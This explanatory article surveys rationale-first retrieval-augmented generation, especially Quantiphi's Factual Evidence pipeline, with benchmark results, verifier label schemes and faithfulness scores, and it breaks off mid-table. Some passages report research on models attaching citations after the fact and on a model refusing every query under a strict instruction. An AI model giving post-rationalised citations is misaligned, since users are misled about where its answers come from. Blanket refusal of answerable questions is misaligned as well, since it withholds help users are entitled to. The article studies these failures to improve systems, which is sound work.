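# Rationale-first retrieval-augmented generation: writing, checking and correcting a rationale before answering

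## Why retrieval alone does not stop hallucination, and what the extra steps are for

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches text relevant to a question, and a language model answers with that text in its prompt. Companies use RAG to answer questions about contracts, medical records and internal manuals. It reduces but does not eliminate hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or that the supplied text does not support. A rationale-first pipeline adds steps between the search and the answer. The model first writes down what the fetched passages say about the question, then a checker compares each statement with the passages, and a corrector repairs the statements that fail. Muneeswaran, Prakash and colleagues at the company Quantiphi described this sequence in *Minimizing Factual Inconsistency and Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) and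 called it Factual Evidence (FE).

### Plain RAG, from question to answer

A language model stores what it learns in training in its numerical parameters, where it is hard to inspect or update. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, called this store parametric memory and paired it with an external store, Wikipedia split into 21 million chunks of up to 100 words. Replacing the external store changes what the system can draw on, without any retraining.

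In plain RAG the model answers directly from the retrieved text, with no separate rationale or check. Sunil, Shravya and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, lay out the procedure as an algorithm. Ahead of time, an encoder turns every document into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a question arrives, the encoder turns that into a vector as well. The retriever picks the few documents that lie nearest, the system joins them to the question in one prompt, and the model writes. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, put this in two lines:

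C = R(q; K)

a = G(q, C)

Here q is the question, K the document collection, R the retriever, C the context (the retrieved passages in the prompt), G the model and a the answer. The model produces its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens:

P(a | q, C) = ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | q, C, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here, θ stands for the model's parameters. The 2020 system instead conditioned on one document d at a time and added up the results, weighting each by the retriever's probability for that document: P(a | q) ≈ Σ P(d | q) · P(a | q, d).

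Either way, the context shifts the probabilities of the answer without restricting them. What the model learned in training still affects every factor through its parameters, and no term compares the finished answer with C. Lewis and colleagues considered this freedom a strength. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering test, their system answered correctly in 11.8% of cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that could only copy from the documents would have scored zero in those cases. The same freedom also lets a model make claims that its documents do not support.

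### How an answer goes wrong

Suppose a pharmacist asks for the maximum daily dose of Tarvexin, an invented drug, for a patient with severe kidney disease. One passage in the product leaflet gives 40 mg for adults in general, but the right answer is 20 mg, which a later passage gives for severe kidney disease.

The retriever might return only the general passage, so the model answers 40 mg. It might return both passages, but the model misreads them and applies the general dose to the kidney patient. Or the model might get the dose right but write "20 mg, taken with food", adding a detail that comes from its training data about other drugs and isn't in the leaflet.

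*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2024) gives the usual names for these errors. Output that contradicts the source, like the misread dose, is an intrinsic hallucination, and output that nobody can verify from the source, like the advice about food, is an extrinsic one. The survey also separates faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instruction or the supplied text or contradict themselves, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or have no basis in them. If the retrieved passage says the Nile's source is in the Great Lakes region, a summary that puts it in "mountain ranges" is a faithfulness hallucination. Crediting Edison with the telephone is a factuality hallucination, whatever the documents contain.

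Missing passages matter most for multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages. Wei and colleagues give the example of a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. A search system can settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches to look up his marriage instead of that of Frederick Douglass, who published it. When they examined the wrong answers of a strong system that searches repeatedly, using GPT-4o-mini as the model, 66–69% lacked at least one required passage. The share rose from 62% for two-step questions to 81% for four-step ones. Evidence can also be found but left out of the final prompt, which *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls "packing failure".

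Wei and colleagues tested a change close to better search. They kept the retriever and the documents fixed but made the system keep a running list of sub-questions it had not yet answered. With one of their two retrievers, wrong answers with a missing passage fell from 382 to 234, but the failures they counted fell only from 551 to 533 in total. More of the remaining failures were cases where the system had the evidence and reasoned badly, settled a sub-question too early, or declined to answer. Part of that shift comes from the labelling, since the running list reveals premature answers that were hidden in the older system. Even so, finding the evidence did not ensure that the model used it well.

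Tests that give the model its documents directly, without a search, isolate this part of the problem. For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance, and included trick questions about people and details that the documents never mention. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 open-weight models invented answers to 1.19% of the trick questions. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could handle that length invented answers to more than 10%. Models that were good at finding facts could still invent answers often. In one comparison, two large Qwen3 models had almost the same overall accuracy, around 90%, but one invented answers to about 15% of the trick questions and the other to about 23%. Roig works for Kamiwaza, an AI company, though the scoring needed neither human graders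 nor a language model as judge.

Commercial retrieval products sometimes fill gaps in their documents from memory. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three of them by loading the same 1,000 documents into each and asking 1,000 factual questions. Wrong answers fell from about 56% for a model without documents to 2–3% with retrieval. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so a system faithful to them should have declined to answer those. Over three rounds, or 54 trials per product, CustomGPT.ai answered 9 times, OpenAI's product 12 times and Google's 53 times. Eighteen questions is a small sample, and the researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but the gap between Google's product and the other two is too wide for chance to explain. Readers also get little warning of the few outright wrong answers, since 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers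 to questions the documents did cover came with citations.

A strict instruction can stop a model from answering from memory, but it can also make the model perform worse. In an experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to answer only from the context received three true but off-topic passages with each question. It declined to answer in all 147 runs, even on questions it could answer unaided. With normally retrieved passages, it scored about six points lower than with none, because it refused whenever the search failed to find the answer. This comparison is loose, since the test without passages needed a different instruction. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered the San Francisco 49ers without retrieval and "Not enough information" with it.

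### Accurate, context-faithful, process-faithful

These results use several standards. Accuracy is the share of answers that match a reference answer. An answer is context-faithful if the context supports it, even if the context is false. It is process-faithful if the reasons or citations given with it reflect how the model reached it.

An answer can be context-faithful and false. Suppose the regulator has since cut the Tarvexin limit for kidney patients to 10 mg, but the index still holds the old leaflet. A model that answers "20 mg" is then faithful to its context but wrong. If the leaflet is current but the retriever returns only the passage on adults in general, a model might still produce "20 mg" from memory, which is correct but not supported by the retrieved passage. A test of accuracy would mark that answer correct. In the experiment by Do Rosario and colleagues, 33 of the 53 unsupported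 answers from Google's product were correct.

Even a correct answer is a problem if the model drew it from memory instead of the retrieved documents. The user cannot check it against those documents, and answering from memory works only where the model's memory happens to be good. Do Rosario and colleagues expect the same behaviour to produce confident fabrications on private documents, about which the model has learned nothing, though they did not test this.

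Progress on one standard does not guarantee progress on the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, scored models separately on recalling facts and on writing long answers that stay within a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on recall (76.4% against 63.2%) but lower on staying within the document (69.0% against 74.2%). The older model's 74.2% was the best result on that test of any model in the December 2025 ranking.

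Process-faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to establish. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished an explanation that reflects the model's true reasoning from one that people merely find convincing, and warned against confusing the two. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, applied the distinction to citations. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have had the answer from training and then attached a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The output is the same in both cases. For a citation to be faithful, they therefore require that the document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally influenced it.

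Nobody can observe that influence directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. These can give different results on different models and tasks, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) estimate that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

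### What the extra steps are for

Plain RAG gives a reader only the finished answer, in which a misread figure looks exactly like a correct one. A rationale-first pipeline makes the model commit earlier, and in smaller pieces. It first writes a rationale, a set of statements each tied to a passage, and the system checks and repairs these before any answer exists. In Factual Evidence the same language model does all the writing and checking, under a different prompt at each step:

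1. Retrieve passages relevant to the question. This is meant to prevent answers from a memory that is outdated or never held the fact.
2. Write the rationale. Tying each statement to a named passage is meant to bring misreadings and additions into the open.
3. Verify each statement against its passage. This is meant to catch statements that contradict the text, go beyond it or draw conclusions that do not follow.
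4. Refine the statements that failed, using the verifier's reasons. This is meant to save a useful statement that contains an error.
5. Answer from the corrected rationale, with citations. This is meant to keep rejected material, and irrelevant parts of the passages, out of the answer.

In the pharmacist's example, with both leaflet passages in the context, the draft rationale wrongly states that the second passage sets a limit of 40 mg in severe kidney disease and advises taking the drug with food. The verifier finds a limit of 20 mg in that passage and nothing about food, so it rejects both statements. The refiner corrects the dose and drops the advice, and the final answer is 20 mg.

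The extra steps help much less when the kidney passage is missing. The model might then write that the first passage sets a limit of 40 mg for adults. The verifier accepts this because it matches the passage, and the final answer may well be 40 mg. A careful verifier might notice that no statement mentions kidney disease, but the refiner would have no text from which to fill the gap. Factual Evidence has no step that sends a new query. Plain RAG has the same limit. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), an overview of systems that search repeatedly, criticises plain RAG for giving the model no way to request missing information once it has begun to write. The extra steps therefore target misreadings and additions from memory, and they leave most of the problem of missing passages to the retriever.

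### Where the sequence comes from

Muneeswaran and colleagues at Quantiphi wrote for specialists in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they reach the market. These specialists collect and analyse reports of side effects, and much of the information they need is scattered across more medical articles than they can read. A language model could speed up the search, but a plausible answer with no source is of little use to someone responsible for drug safety. The researchers therefore required that users be able to trace each response to its source, often in a company's own databases, and argued that plain RAG did not meet this requirement. They expected the same need in law, finance and education.

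They reported gains over plain RAG in accuracy and faithfulness on two sets of medical questions. They called an answer faithful if every claim in it follows from the context, which is context-faithfulness. They also wrote that the rationale provides "insights into how the model arrived at this answer", but that is a claim about process-faithfulness, which they did not measure.

The ingredients were already known in 2023. Chain-of-thought prompting, introduced in 2022, had models write out intermediate steps before answering, which reasoning models now do at length because of their training. Reflexion, from 2023, had a model write notes on its failed attempts and use them in the next one. Correcting errors after the text is written is older, and Quantiphi's researchers cite work from 2020 on repairing factual mistakes in finished summaries. This approach is still used. *Detecting and Repairing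 Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that splits suspect answers into single claims, checks each against the source, and removes, replaces or rewrites the unsupported ones. Factual Evidence checks and repairs the rationale before the answer is written, so the model works from statements that have passed the check.

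## Writing the rationale before the answer

Each token that a language model writes depends on those before it, so a rationale can influence the answer only if the model writes the rationale first. For a question q and context C, the probability of a rationale r followed by an answer a is

P(r, a | q, C) = P(r | q, C) · P(a | q, C, r)

If the model writes the answer before the rationale, their joint probability is P(a | q, C) · P(r | q, C, a). The model then chooses its answer as it would in plain RAG, and the rationale can only justify that choice.

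### One statement per passage

Factual Evidence produces its rationale with a single prompt containing the question q and the retrieved passages c₁ … cₖ. The model returns statements r₁ … rₖ, one for each passage. A passage can be a paragraph, text from the web, or a fact in the form subject–relation–object. Each passage has an identifier, such as PID-1 for the first paragraph, and each statement includes at least one identifier. Muneeswaran and colleagues ask the model to cover both what a passage states and what it implies.

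The question in the worked example is how the drug eflornithine affects hair growth and cell division. The first statement, labelled PID-1, is that the drug blocks an enzyme involved in cell division and so affects how fast hair grows. A reader who doubts this needs to check only one passage. The verifier can likewise compare one short statement with one passage instead of searching the whole context. Because there should be as many statements as passages, a skipped passage is easy to spot.

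The same rule makes the model write about passages that do not help. The fourth paragraph in the example is about finasteride, a different drug, which treats hair loss. The model reported that finasteride increases hair growth and inferred that eflornithine may decrease it. The paragraph does not support that inference, and the verifier rejected it.

Writing one statement per passage works poorly for multi-hop questions, because the model doesn't have to combine the passages before it answers. Suppose the pharmacist asks for the Tarvexin limit for a patient with a kidney filtration rate of 25 ml per minute. One passage classes rates below 30 as severe kidney disease, and another sets a limit of 20 mg in severe kidney disease. The model can describe both passages correctly without stating this patient's limit. It then works out the limit only when it writes the answer, after the verifier has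 finished.

The model could instead put the conclusion into one of the statements, but that statement would rest on two passages, and a verifier that checked only the named passage would find half the support missing. The finasteride statement has this problem too. It names only PID-4 but also relies on eflornithine's effect on cell division, which comes from another paragraph. PubMedQA, one of the two test sets Muneeswaran and colleagues used, barely tests this weakness because it pairs each question with a single research abstract.

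Other systems handle these two problems differently. In *Chain-of-Note* (2023), the model also writes one note per document, but the notes can take three forms. A document may answer the question directly, or it may give background that the model combines with its own knowledge. If the documents are irrelevant and the model does not know the answer, it responds "unknown". In *DeepNote* (2024), the model keeps a single running note instead of one per document. It adds useful text from each new batch of documents, then uses the note to propose two further search queries. This suits multi-hop questions, since a fact found in one search can guide the next. But the instructions for extending the note require only the documents' original wording, not their identifiers, so a reader may have to search for the source of a sentence.

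### Quoting evidence, then combining it

A system can also keep the link to each document and add a separate step for combining them. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning*, trained models to write three parts in a single pass:

1. Relevance. The model judges whether the documents bear on the question and explains why. If they do not, it may answer from its own knowledge.
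2. Evidence. It quotes key passages from the relevant documents and gives a reason for each quotation.
3. Analysis. It combines the evidence into a long answer with citations, then gives a short answer of at most ten words.

The quotations locate evidence more precisely than the identifiers in Factual Evidence, which point to whole passages. A text search can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but not that the reason beside it is sound. In the analysis, the model can write down a conclusion that depends on several documents.

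To teach this format, the researchers had GPT-4 write 10,000 examples and kept 2,000, discarding those with wrong final answers and long answers with poor citations. They then fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 2, an open-weight model. The larger one, with 13 billion parameters, scored 41.4% on Natural Questions, against 32.7% for the chat version of Llama 2 with ordinary retrieval. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, it scored 83.9% against 53.4%.

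Much of this improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Xia and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same examples with the rationales removed. Compared with that model, the one trained with rationales scored only 1.2 points higher on Natural Questions and 0.2 points lower on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities. It scored 11.1 points higher on FEVER. It also gave better citations on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers. Its citation precision, which measures whether individual citations support the text, was 66.3%, compared with 47.2% for the model trained without rationales.

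The FEVER gain depends heavily on the relevance step. Without it, the 13-billion-parameter model lost 11.7 points on FEVER but only 1.5 on Natural Questions. "Not enough information" is one of FEVER's three verdicts, and the model gives it as soon as it judges all the documents irrelevant. On Natural Questions, the evidence step mattered most, and removing it lowered the score by 4.2 points.

In another test, Xia and colleagues gave the finished rationales to models that had not had this training. Llama 2's score rose from 32.7% to 38.3% on Natural Questions and from 53.4% to 79.2% on FEVER. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the rationales include the analysis, which is itself a long answer. Llama 2 may have copied the conclusion from that analysis.

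### Explaining an answer that is already known

Xia and colleagues used GPT-4 to write their examples, but in *InstructRAG*, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) had a model write its own. They gave Llama-3-8B a training question, the retrieved documents and the correct answer, and asked it to identify the useful documents and explain how they lead to that answer. The model then learns to write a rationale that ends in an answer to a new question, without being given the answer. It learns this either from a few sample rationales in its prompt or through fine-tuning on thousands of them.

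The researchers checked the quality of the sample rationales by testing whether each contained the correct answer. When at least one retrieved document contained the answer, 98% of the rationales did too. Across all training questions, the figure was 89%, because sometimes no retrieved document was relevant. This check shows whether a rationale reaches the right answer, but not whether the documents support its reasoning.

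One comparison isolates the value of the rationales. Two versions of Llama-3-8B received the same instruction and two sample questions each, but the samples came with rationales for one and bare answers for the other. The rationales raised accuracy on all five test sets, by 1.1 points on PopQA, about 2 to 3 points on three others, and 5.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the multi-hop set.

Fine-tuning on rationales instead of answers alone gave larger gains, including 9.1 points on Natural Questions. But the scoring counts any output that contains the reference answer as correct, which favours long outputs, as Wei, Chen and Meng acknowledge. When they used GPT-4o to judge the same outputs, the gain on Natural Questions shrank to 4.6 points.

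They also had the model write sample rationales from memory, given the known answer but no documents. Fine-tuning on these kept about two-thirds of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning on PopQA and a little over a third on ASQA. Part of the benefit may therefore come from learning to write an explanation before answering.

### Accuracy on medical questions

*Reason and Verify* (Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot, 2026) extends InstructRAG with a checker modelled on Factual Evidence's verifier. A keyword search picks 20 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and a reranking model keeps the five most relevant. If these look like a poor match, as they did for about 8–12% of questions, GPT-4o rewrites the query and the system searches again. Llama-3-8B then writes a rationale and a provisional answer, and GPT-4o labels each statement in the rationale.

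The system returns the provisional answer regardless of the labels, so its accuracy scores reflect the effect of writing a rationale, not of checking or correcting it.

The researchers used 618 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a set written by biomedical experts, and 500 questions from PubMedQA, where the answer can also be "maybe". They withheld each PubMedQA question's usual abstract, so the system had to find its own evidence. Without reranking or sample questions, asking for a rationale raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.8% on BioASQ and from 70.0% to 73.0% on PubMedQA. The PubMedQA score beats a published result of 70.6% for GPT-4 with retrieval, and Khan and colleagues attribute this lead to the rationale. But plain RAG with the same small model already reached 70.0%, so the rationale added only three points.

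Adding worked examples to the prompt had a much larger effect, often for the worse:

| Accuracy (%) by number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, fixed examples, no reranking | 85.8 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 77.7 | 70.4 |
| BioASQ, fixed examples, reranking | 87.4 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 76.4 | 71.7 |
| BioASQ, similar examples, reranking | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 86.2 |
| PubMedQA, fixed examples, no reranking | 73.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 47.5 |
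| PubMedQA, fixed examples, reranking | 72.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| PubMedQA, similar examples, reranking | 72.5 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 66.5 | 69.0 |

With four fixed examples, BioASQ accuracy fell to 70.4%, well below plain RAG. Using the training questions most similar to the new one as examples avoided this drop and gave the best result, 89.1% with three examples. The fair comparison is with three fixed examples and the same reranking, which scored 76.4%. Three similar examples scored only 1.7 points higher than no examples. On PubMedQA, accuracy was lower with every set of examples than with none.

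InstructRAG's accuracy, by contrast, rose with more examples, although both systems used Llama-3-8B. Its examples come from a model that had access to the correct answer, and they leave out the documents to save space. Khan and colleagues suggest that on PubMedQA, the examples leave less room for evidence in the prompt and can bias the model towards certain answers. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. Similar examples could also help without improving the reasoning, since the answer to a closely related question can be a hint. The researchers removed near-duplicate questions to limit this.

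The basic gain from writing a rationale, about 22 more correct answers on BioASQ and 15 on PubMedQA, is less certain than the effect of the examples. Khan and colleagues report one score per setting, with no confidence intervals or significance tests. Given the number of questions, each BioASQ score has a margin of error of about three points either way, and each PubMedQA score about four. Comparing the two systems question by question could show more precisely whether the gain is real, but the paper does not include this comparison.

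It is also unclear whether the model was allowed to use knowledge from outside the retrieved passages. According to the method section, the prompt bars it. But the prompt printed in the appendix tells the model to "answer from your own knowledge without referencing them" if the documents are not useful, and then to output "ANSWER UNAVAILABLE" if no document supports an answer. Some correct answers may therefore come from memory, and how many cannot be determined from accuracy alone.

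### The same documents, with and without reasoning

*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. The paper is mainly about a training method called CRAFT, but it also reports results for models without that training. Each model received multi-hop questions with a fixed set of documents, some useful and some distracting. It either gave only an answer or wrote out its reasoning first. The score was exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer after minor clean-up, so a long output gets no credit for mentioning the right answer in passing.

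For Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, reasoning before answering raised exact match from 31.4% to 38.4% on MuSiQue, from 53.4% to 60.1% on HotpotQA and from 51.0% to 60.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Both conditions used the same retriever, documents and model, so the difference comes from what the prompt asked the model to write.

Formatting may still explain part of the difference. Qwen2.5-7B followed the required format in only 15% of its answer-only outputs, against 62% when it reasoned first. Many badly formatted answers evidently still counted as correct, since on HotpotQA 53% of the answer-only outputs were correct and only 11% had the right format. Others may have lost credit because of their format.

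The result also does not carry over to every model. Liu and colleagues ran both conditions on nine models, and Qwen2.5-7B was the only one that improved on all three test sets:

| Change in exact match when the model reasons first (points) | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0 | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −5.4 | −8.4 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.5 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
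| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.0 | +6.7 | +9.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | +0.5 | +8.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.9 | +0.6 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | +1.2 | −2.8 | +5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −5.4 | −2.5 | +4.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −4.1 | −2.8 | −0.8 |

The two smallest models did worse on nearly everything, perhaps because they struggle to write useful reasoning. Some of the stronger models, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, can reason internally before they write any visible output, so they may have reasoned even in the answer-only condition. A written rationale would then add less, at least for accuracy. Only 2WikiMultiHopQA shows a gain for most of the models.

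Requirements that make a rationale easier to trace can reduce how much it improves answers. When Qwen2.5-7B had to first list the documents it would rely on and then reason, its exact match was 4 to 6 points lower than with reasoning alone, though still higher than with no reasoning.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

Exact match scores only the final answer, so it cannot show why Qwen2.5-7B did better when writing a rationale first. Writing may have made the model use the documents more carefully or recall more from its training, or the model may have benefited from the extra computation before answering. The experiment also cannot show whether reasoning first makes answers better supported, because the answer-only outputs contain no reasoning to compare.

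A model can reach a wrong answer through supported reasoning, or a correct answer through faulty reasoning. On MuSiQue, an LLM judge accepted 77% of Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning as consistent and supported, but only 38% of its answers matched the reference. One question was about the average income in a television producer's home country. Using a longer format, the model identified Aaron Spelling, confused him with someone else, concluded that he was English, and then gave the American figure, which was correct.

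Wei, Chen and Meng show a similar case. Asked where Catherine Tishem was born, the model wrote that the documents pointed to Antwerp and implied that she was not born in Norwich. It then answered "Norwich", which matches the reference answer. They suggest that the model took the answer from memory.

A model can quote a document accurately and still reason wrongly from it. Xia and colleagues illustrate Self-Reasoning with a question about when the film *Catch Me If You Can* was made. The model quotes a document in which the start of filming moves from January 2002 to February 7, but it writes April in the reason it gives beside the quotation. It also quotes a document about a different film, released in 1989, and treats it as evidence about this one. Its final answer, 2002, is correct.

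## Checking each statement against the retrieved text

In Factual Evidence, the verifier's prompt contains the question, the passages and the whole rationale. For each statement, the model returns a label, a written reason and a verdict of correct or incorrect. Only the statements judged incorrect go to the refiner.

### From statements to a verdict

A sentence can be partly right, so the first task is to split the rationale into single claims. "20 mg, taken with food" combines a dose that the Tarvexin leaflet supports with advice that it does not, and one label cannot describe both. In *Reason and Verify*, Khan and colleagues cut the rationale at sentence boundaries, at list separators and at words such as "because", "therefore" and "however". If a fragment makes no sense alone, they rejoin it to the clause before it. The rule is mechanical, so human and model verifiers label the same units.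 But cutting at "therefore" separates a conclusion from its premises, and a verifier could accept both halves without judging whether one follows from the other.

Each claim must then be matched to a passage. Factual Evidence and *Reason and Verify* use the identifiers that the model wrote beside its statements. Another method takes less computation because it needs no second call to a language model, and it needs no identifiers. It turns claims and passages into vectors, as a retriever does, and treats a claim as supported if a passage lies close to it. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested this on 5,767 answers from six models. For three Llama 2 models, supported answers scored slightly higher than hallucinated ones, as intended. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, hallucinated answers scored higher. One hallucinated GPT-4 answer, about cleaning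 under a laptop keyboard, got the highest possible score because its wording closely followed the passages. The differences were small, and GPT-4 hallucinated in only 4.4% of its answers, so its result rests on few cases. Still, the method could accept a wrong number. Sentences giving the Tarvexin limit as 20 mg and 40 mg are almost identical in topic and wording, so their vectors would lie close together.

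The refiner uses the written reason to see what to fix, but the reason can disagree with the label. In the eflornithine example, the verifier rejected the inference from finasteride, and the refiner changed the statement to say that the facts gave no logical basis for it. On the second check, the verifier labelled the revised statement implicitly correct but wrote that the information was "explicitly stated in PID-4". That paragraph describes trials of finasteride and does not discuss the inference.

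Finally, the system combines the labels into a verdict on the whole text. The strictest rule rejects the text if one claim fails. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels each fragment of an answer and rejects the answer when the share of bad fragments exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of zero, one bad fragment is enough to reject the answer. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms, but a long answer can then pass despite an error such as a wrong dose.

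### Six labels and eight

Muneeswaran and colleagues name six labels for Factual Evidence without defining them. Khan and colleagues define all six and add two for statements that cite an irrelevant passage. In the examples below, passage 1 of the Tarvexin leaflet sets a general adult limit of 40 mg, passage 2 sets a limit of 20 mg in severe kidney disease, and passage 3 covers storage.

| Label | Meaning | Example, with the passage it cites | Scheme |
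|---|---|---|---|
| CORRECT-EXPLICIT | The passage states it, in the same or other words | "The limit in severe kidney disease is 20 mg" (2) | Both |
| CORRECT-IMPLICIT | It follows logically from the passages | "Severe kidney disease halves the limit" (1, 2) | Both |
| CORRECT-ADDITIONAL | It uses the passage accurately and adds a true, relevant outside detail | "The limit is 20 mg, and damaged kidneys clear many drugs more slowly" (2) | Both |
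| CORRECT-MISSING | The conclusion is right, but the cited passage is irrelevant | "The limit in severe kidney disease is 20 mg" (3) | *Reason and Verify* only |
| INCORRECT-FALSE | It contradicts the passage | "The limit in severe kidney disease is 40 mg" (2) | Both |
| INCORRECT-DEVIATING | It is off-topic | "Many patients dislike blister packs" (2) | Both |
| INCORRECT-ILLOGICAL | It contradicts itself or reasons badly | "Kidney disease lowers the limit, so healthy adults need no limit" (2) | Both |
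| INCORRECT-MISSING | The reasoning is wrong and the cited passage is irrelevant | "The limit in severe kidney disease is 60 mg" (3) | *Reason and Verify* only |

Neither scheme has a clear place for a statement that is relevant and plausible but absent from the passages, such as the advice to take Tarvexin with food. A strict verifier would reject it, but a verifier that relies on its training can label it CORRECT-ADDITIONAL even though the leaflet does not mention food. The check then accepts an unsupported detail that it should reject.

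### A perfect score without support

Khan and colleagues turn their labels into a faithfulness score. For a rationale R with n statements,

Faith(R) = (1/n) Σⱼ Iⱼ

where Iⱼ is 1 if statement j has any of the four "correct" labels and 0 otherwise. They describe the result as the proportion of supported statements, but two of those four labels cover content that the cited passages do not support.

Suppose a rationale has five statements. One is explicit in its passage, one is implicit, one adds an outside detail, and two are right but cite the storage passage. All five have "correct" labels, so

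Faith(R) = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.0

The cited passages fully support only the first two statements. Counting only explicit and implicit statements would give a score of 2/5, or 0.4. A rationale made up entirely of CORRECT-MISSING statements would also score 1.0, even though no cited passage supports any of it. The score therefore mixes accuracy with context-faithfulness.

Counting only supported statements would fix this, but the score would still give every statement equal weight. Nine supported statements about storage and one wrong dose would score 0.9. The score also wouldn't reveal that a retrieved passage is false, because a statement that repeats the passage counts as supported.

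### The same model again, or a different one

Using one model for every step, as Factual Evidence does, is simple, but the model may misread a passage the same way twice. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking in advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. It also recognised about 93% of its own correct responses but 85% of GPT-5's. The benchmark's problems come without passages, so the effect may be smaller when a model can compare a short statement with a text.

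*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested whether a second pass by the same model shows which answers are reliable. For several models, the second pass was more informative than the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Its advantage was smaller over a better measure taken from the first pass. In one setting, the results varied between models and, for some models, with the wording of the prompt. These results suggest that a second pass can detect fragile reasoning in the model's own work and still accept a fluent but false answer.

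A different model is less likely to share the writer's mistakes, but it has to be good enough to find them. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three verifiers compared, could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. *Reason and Verify* uses a stronger model, GPT-4o, to label rationales from Llama-3-8B. A separate judge can come close to human labels. In CRAFT, Liu and colleagues found 93% agreement on average over 500 samples.

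Khan and colleagues ran a much smaller comparison. Two people with experience in language processing scored four rationales, and GPT-4o scored the same four:

| Faith(R) given by | First rationale | Second rationale | Third rationale | Fourth rationale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

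GPT-4o never scored a rationale lower than either person did. The researchers suggest that it may accept implicit reasoning too readily, but acknowledge that four examples chosen for convenience cannot establish this. The two people's scores also differed more from each other, on average, than the first person's did from GPT-4o's. All three used the scale on which unsupported content can count as correct.

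### Claim by claim, first in parts and then in full

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker with a stricter standard, under which a claim that is true but absent from the context fails. The checker labels each claim as entailed (the context supports it), contradicted, or baseless (the context neither supports nor contradicts it). It checks finished answers, but the same procedure could check a rationale.

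It works in four stages:

1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims that make sense alone. It does not see the context, so the context cannot influence how it words them. It must keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may".
2. The system divides the context into overlapping blocks of sentences, and the model checks every claim against every block. One contradiction makes the claim contradicted. Failing that, one supporting block makes it entailed, and otherwise it is baseless.
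3. The model checks each claim again against the full context. If a block supported or contradicted the claim, the model receives that block as a hint, but it must find the evidence again in the full text.
4. The system combines the labels. One contradicted claim makes the whole answer contradicted. If there is none, one baseless claim makes the answer baseless.

The researchers illustrate this with four sentences about a subscription. The first limits a promotional extension to the free-trial plan. The second limits it to new users and requires an identity check. The third gives the length of the trial as 14 days, and the fourth allows eligible users one extension of seven days. With blocks of two sentences, the five claims in the answer fare as follows:

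| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | After blocks | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Baseless | Contradicted | Contradicted |
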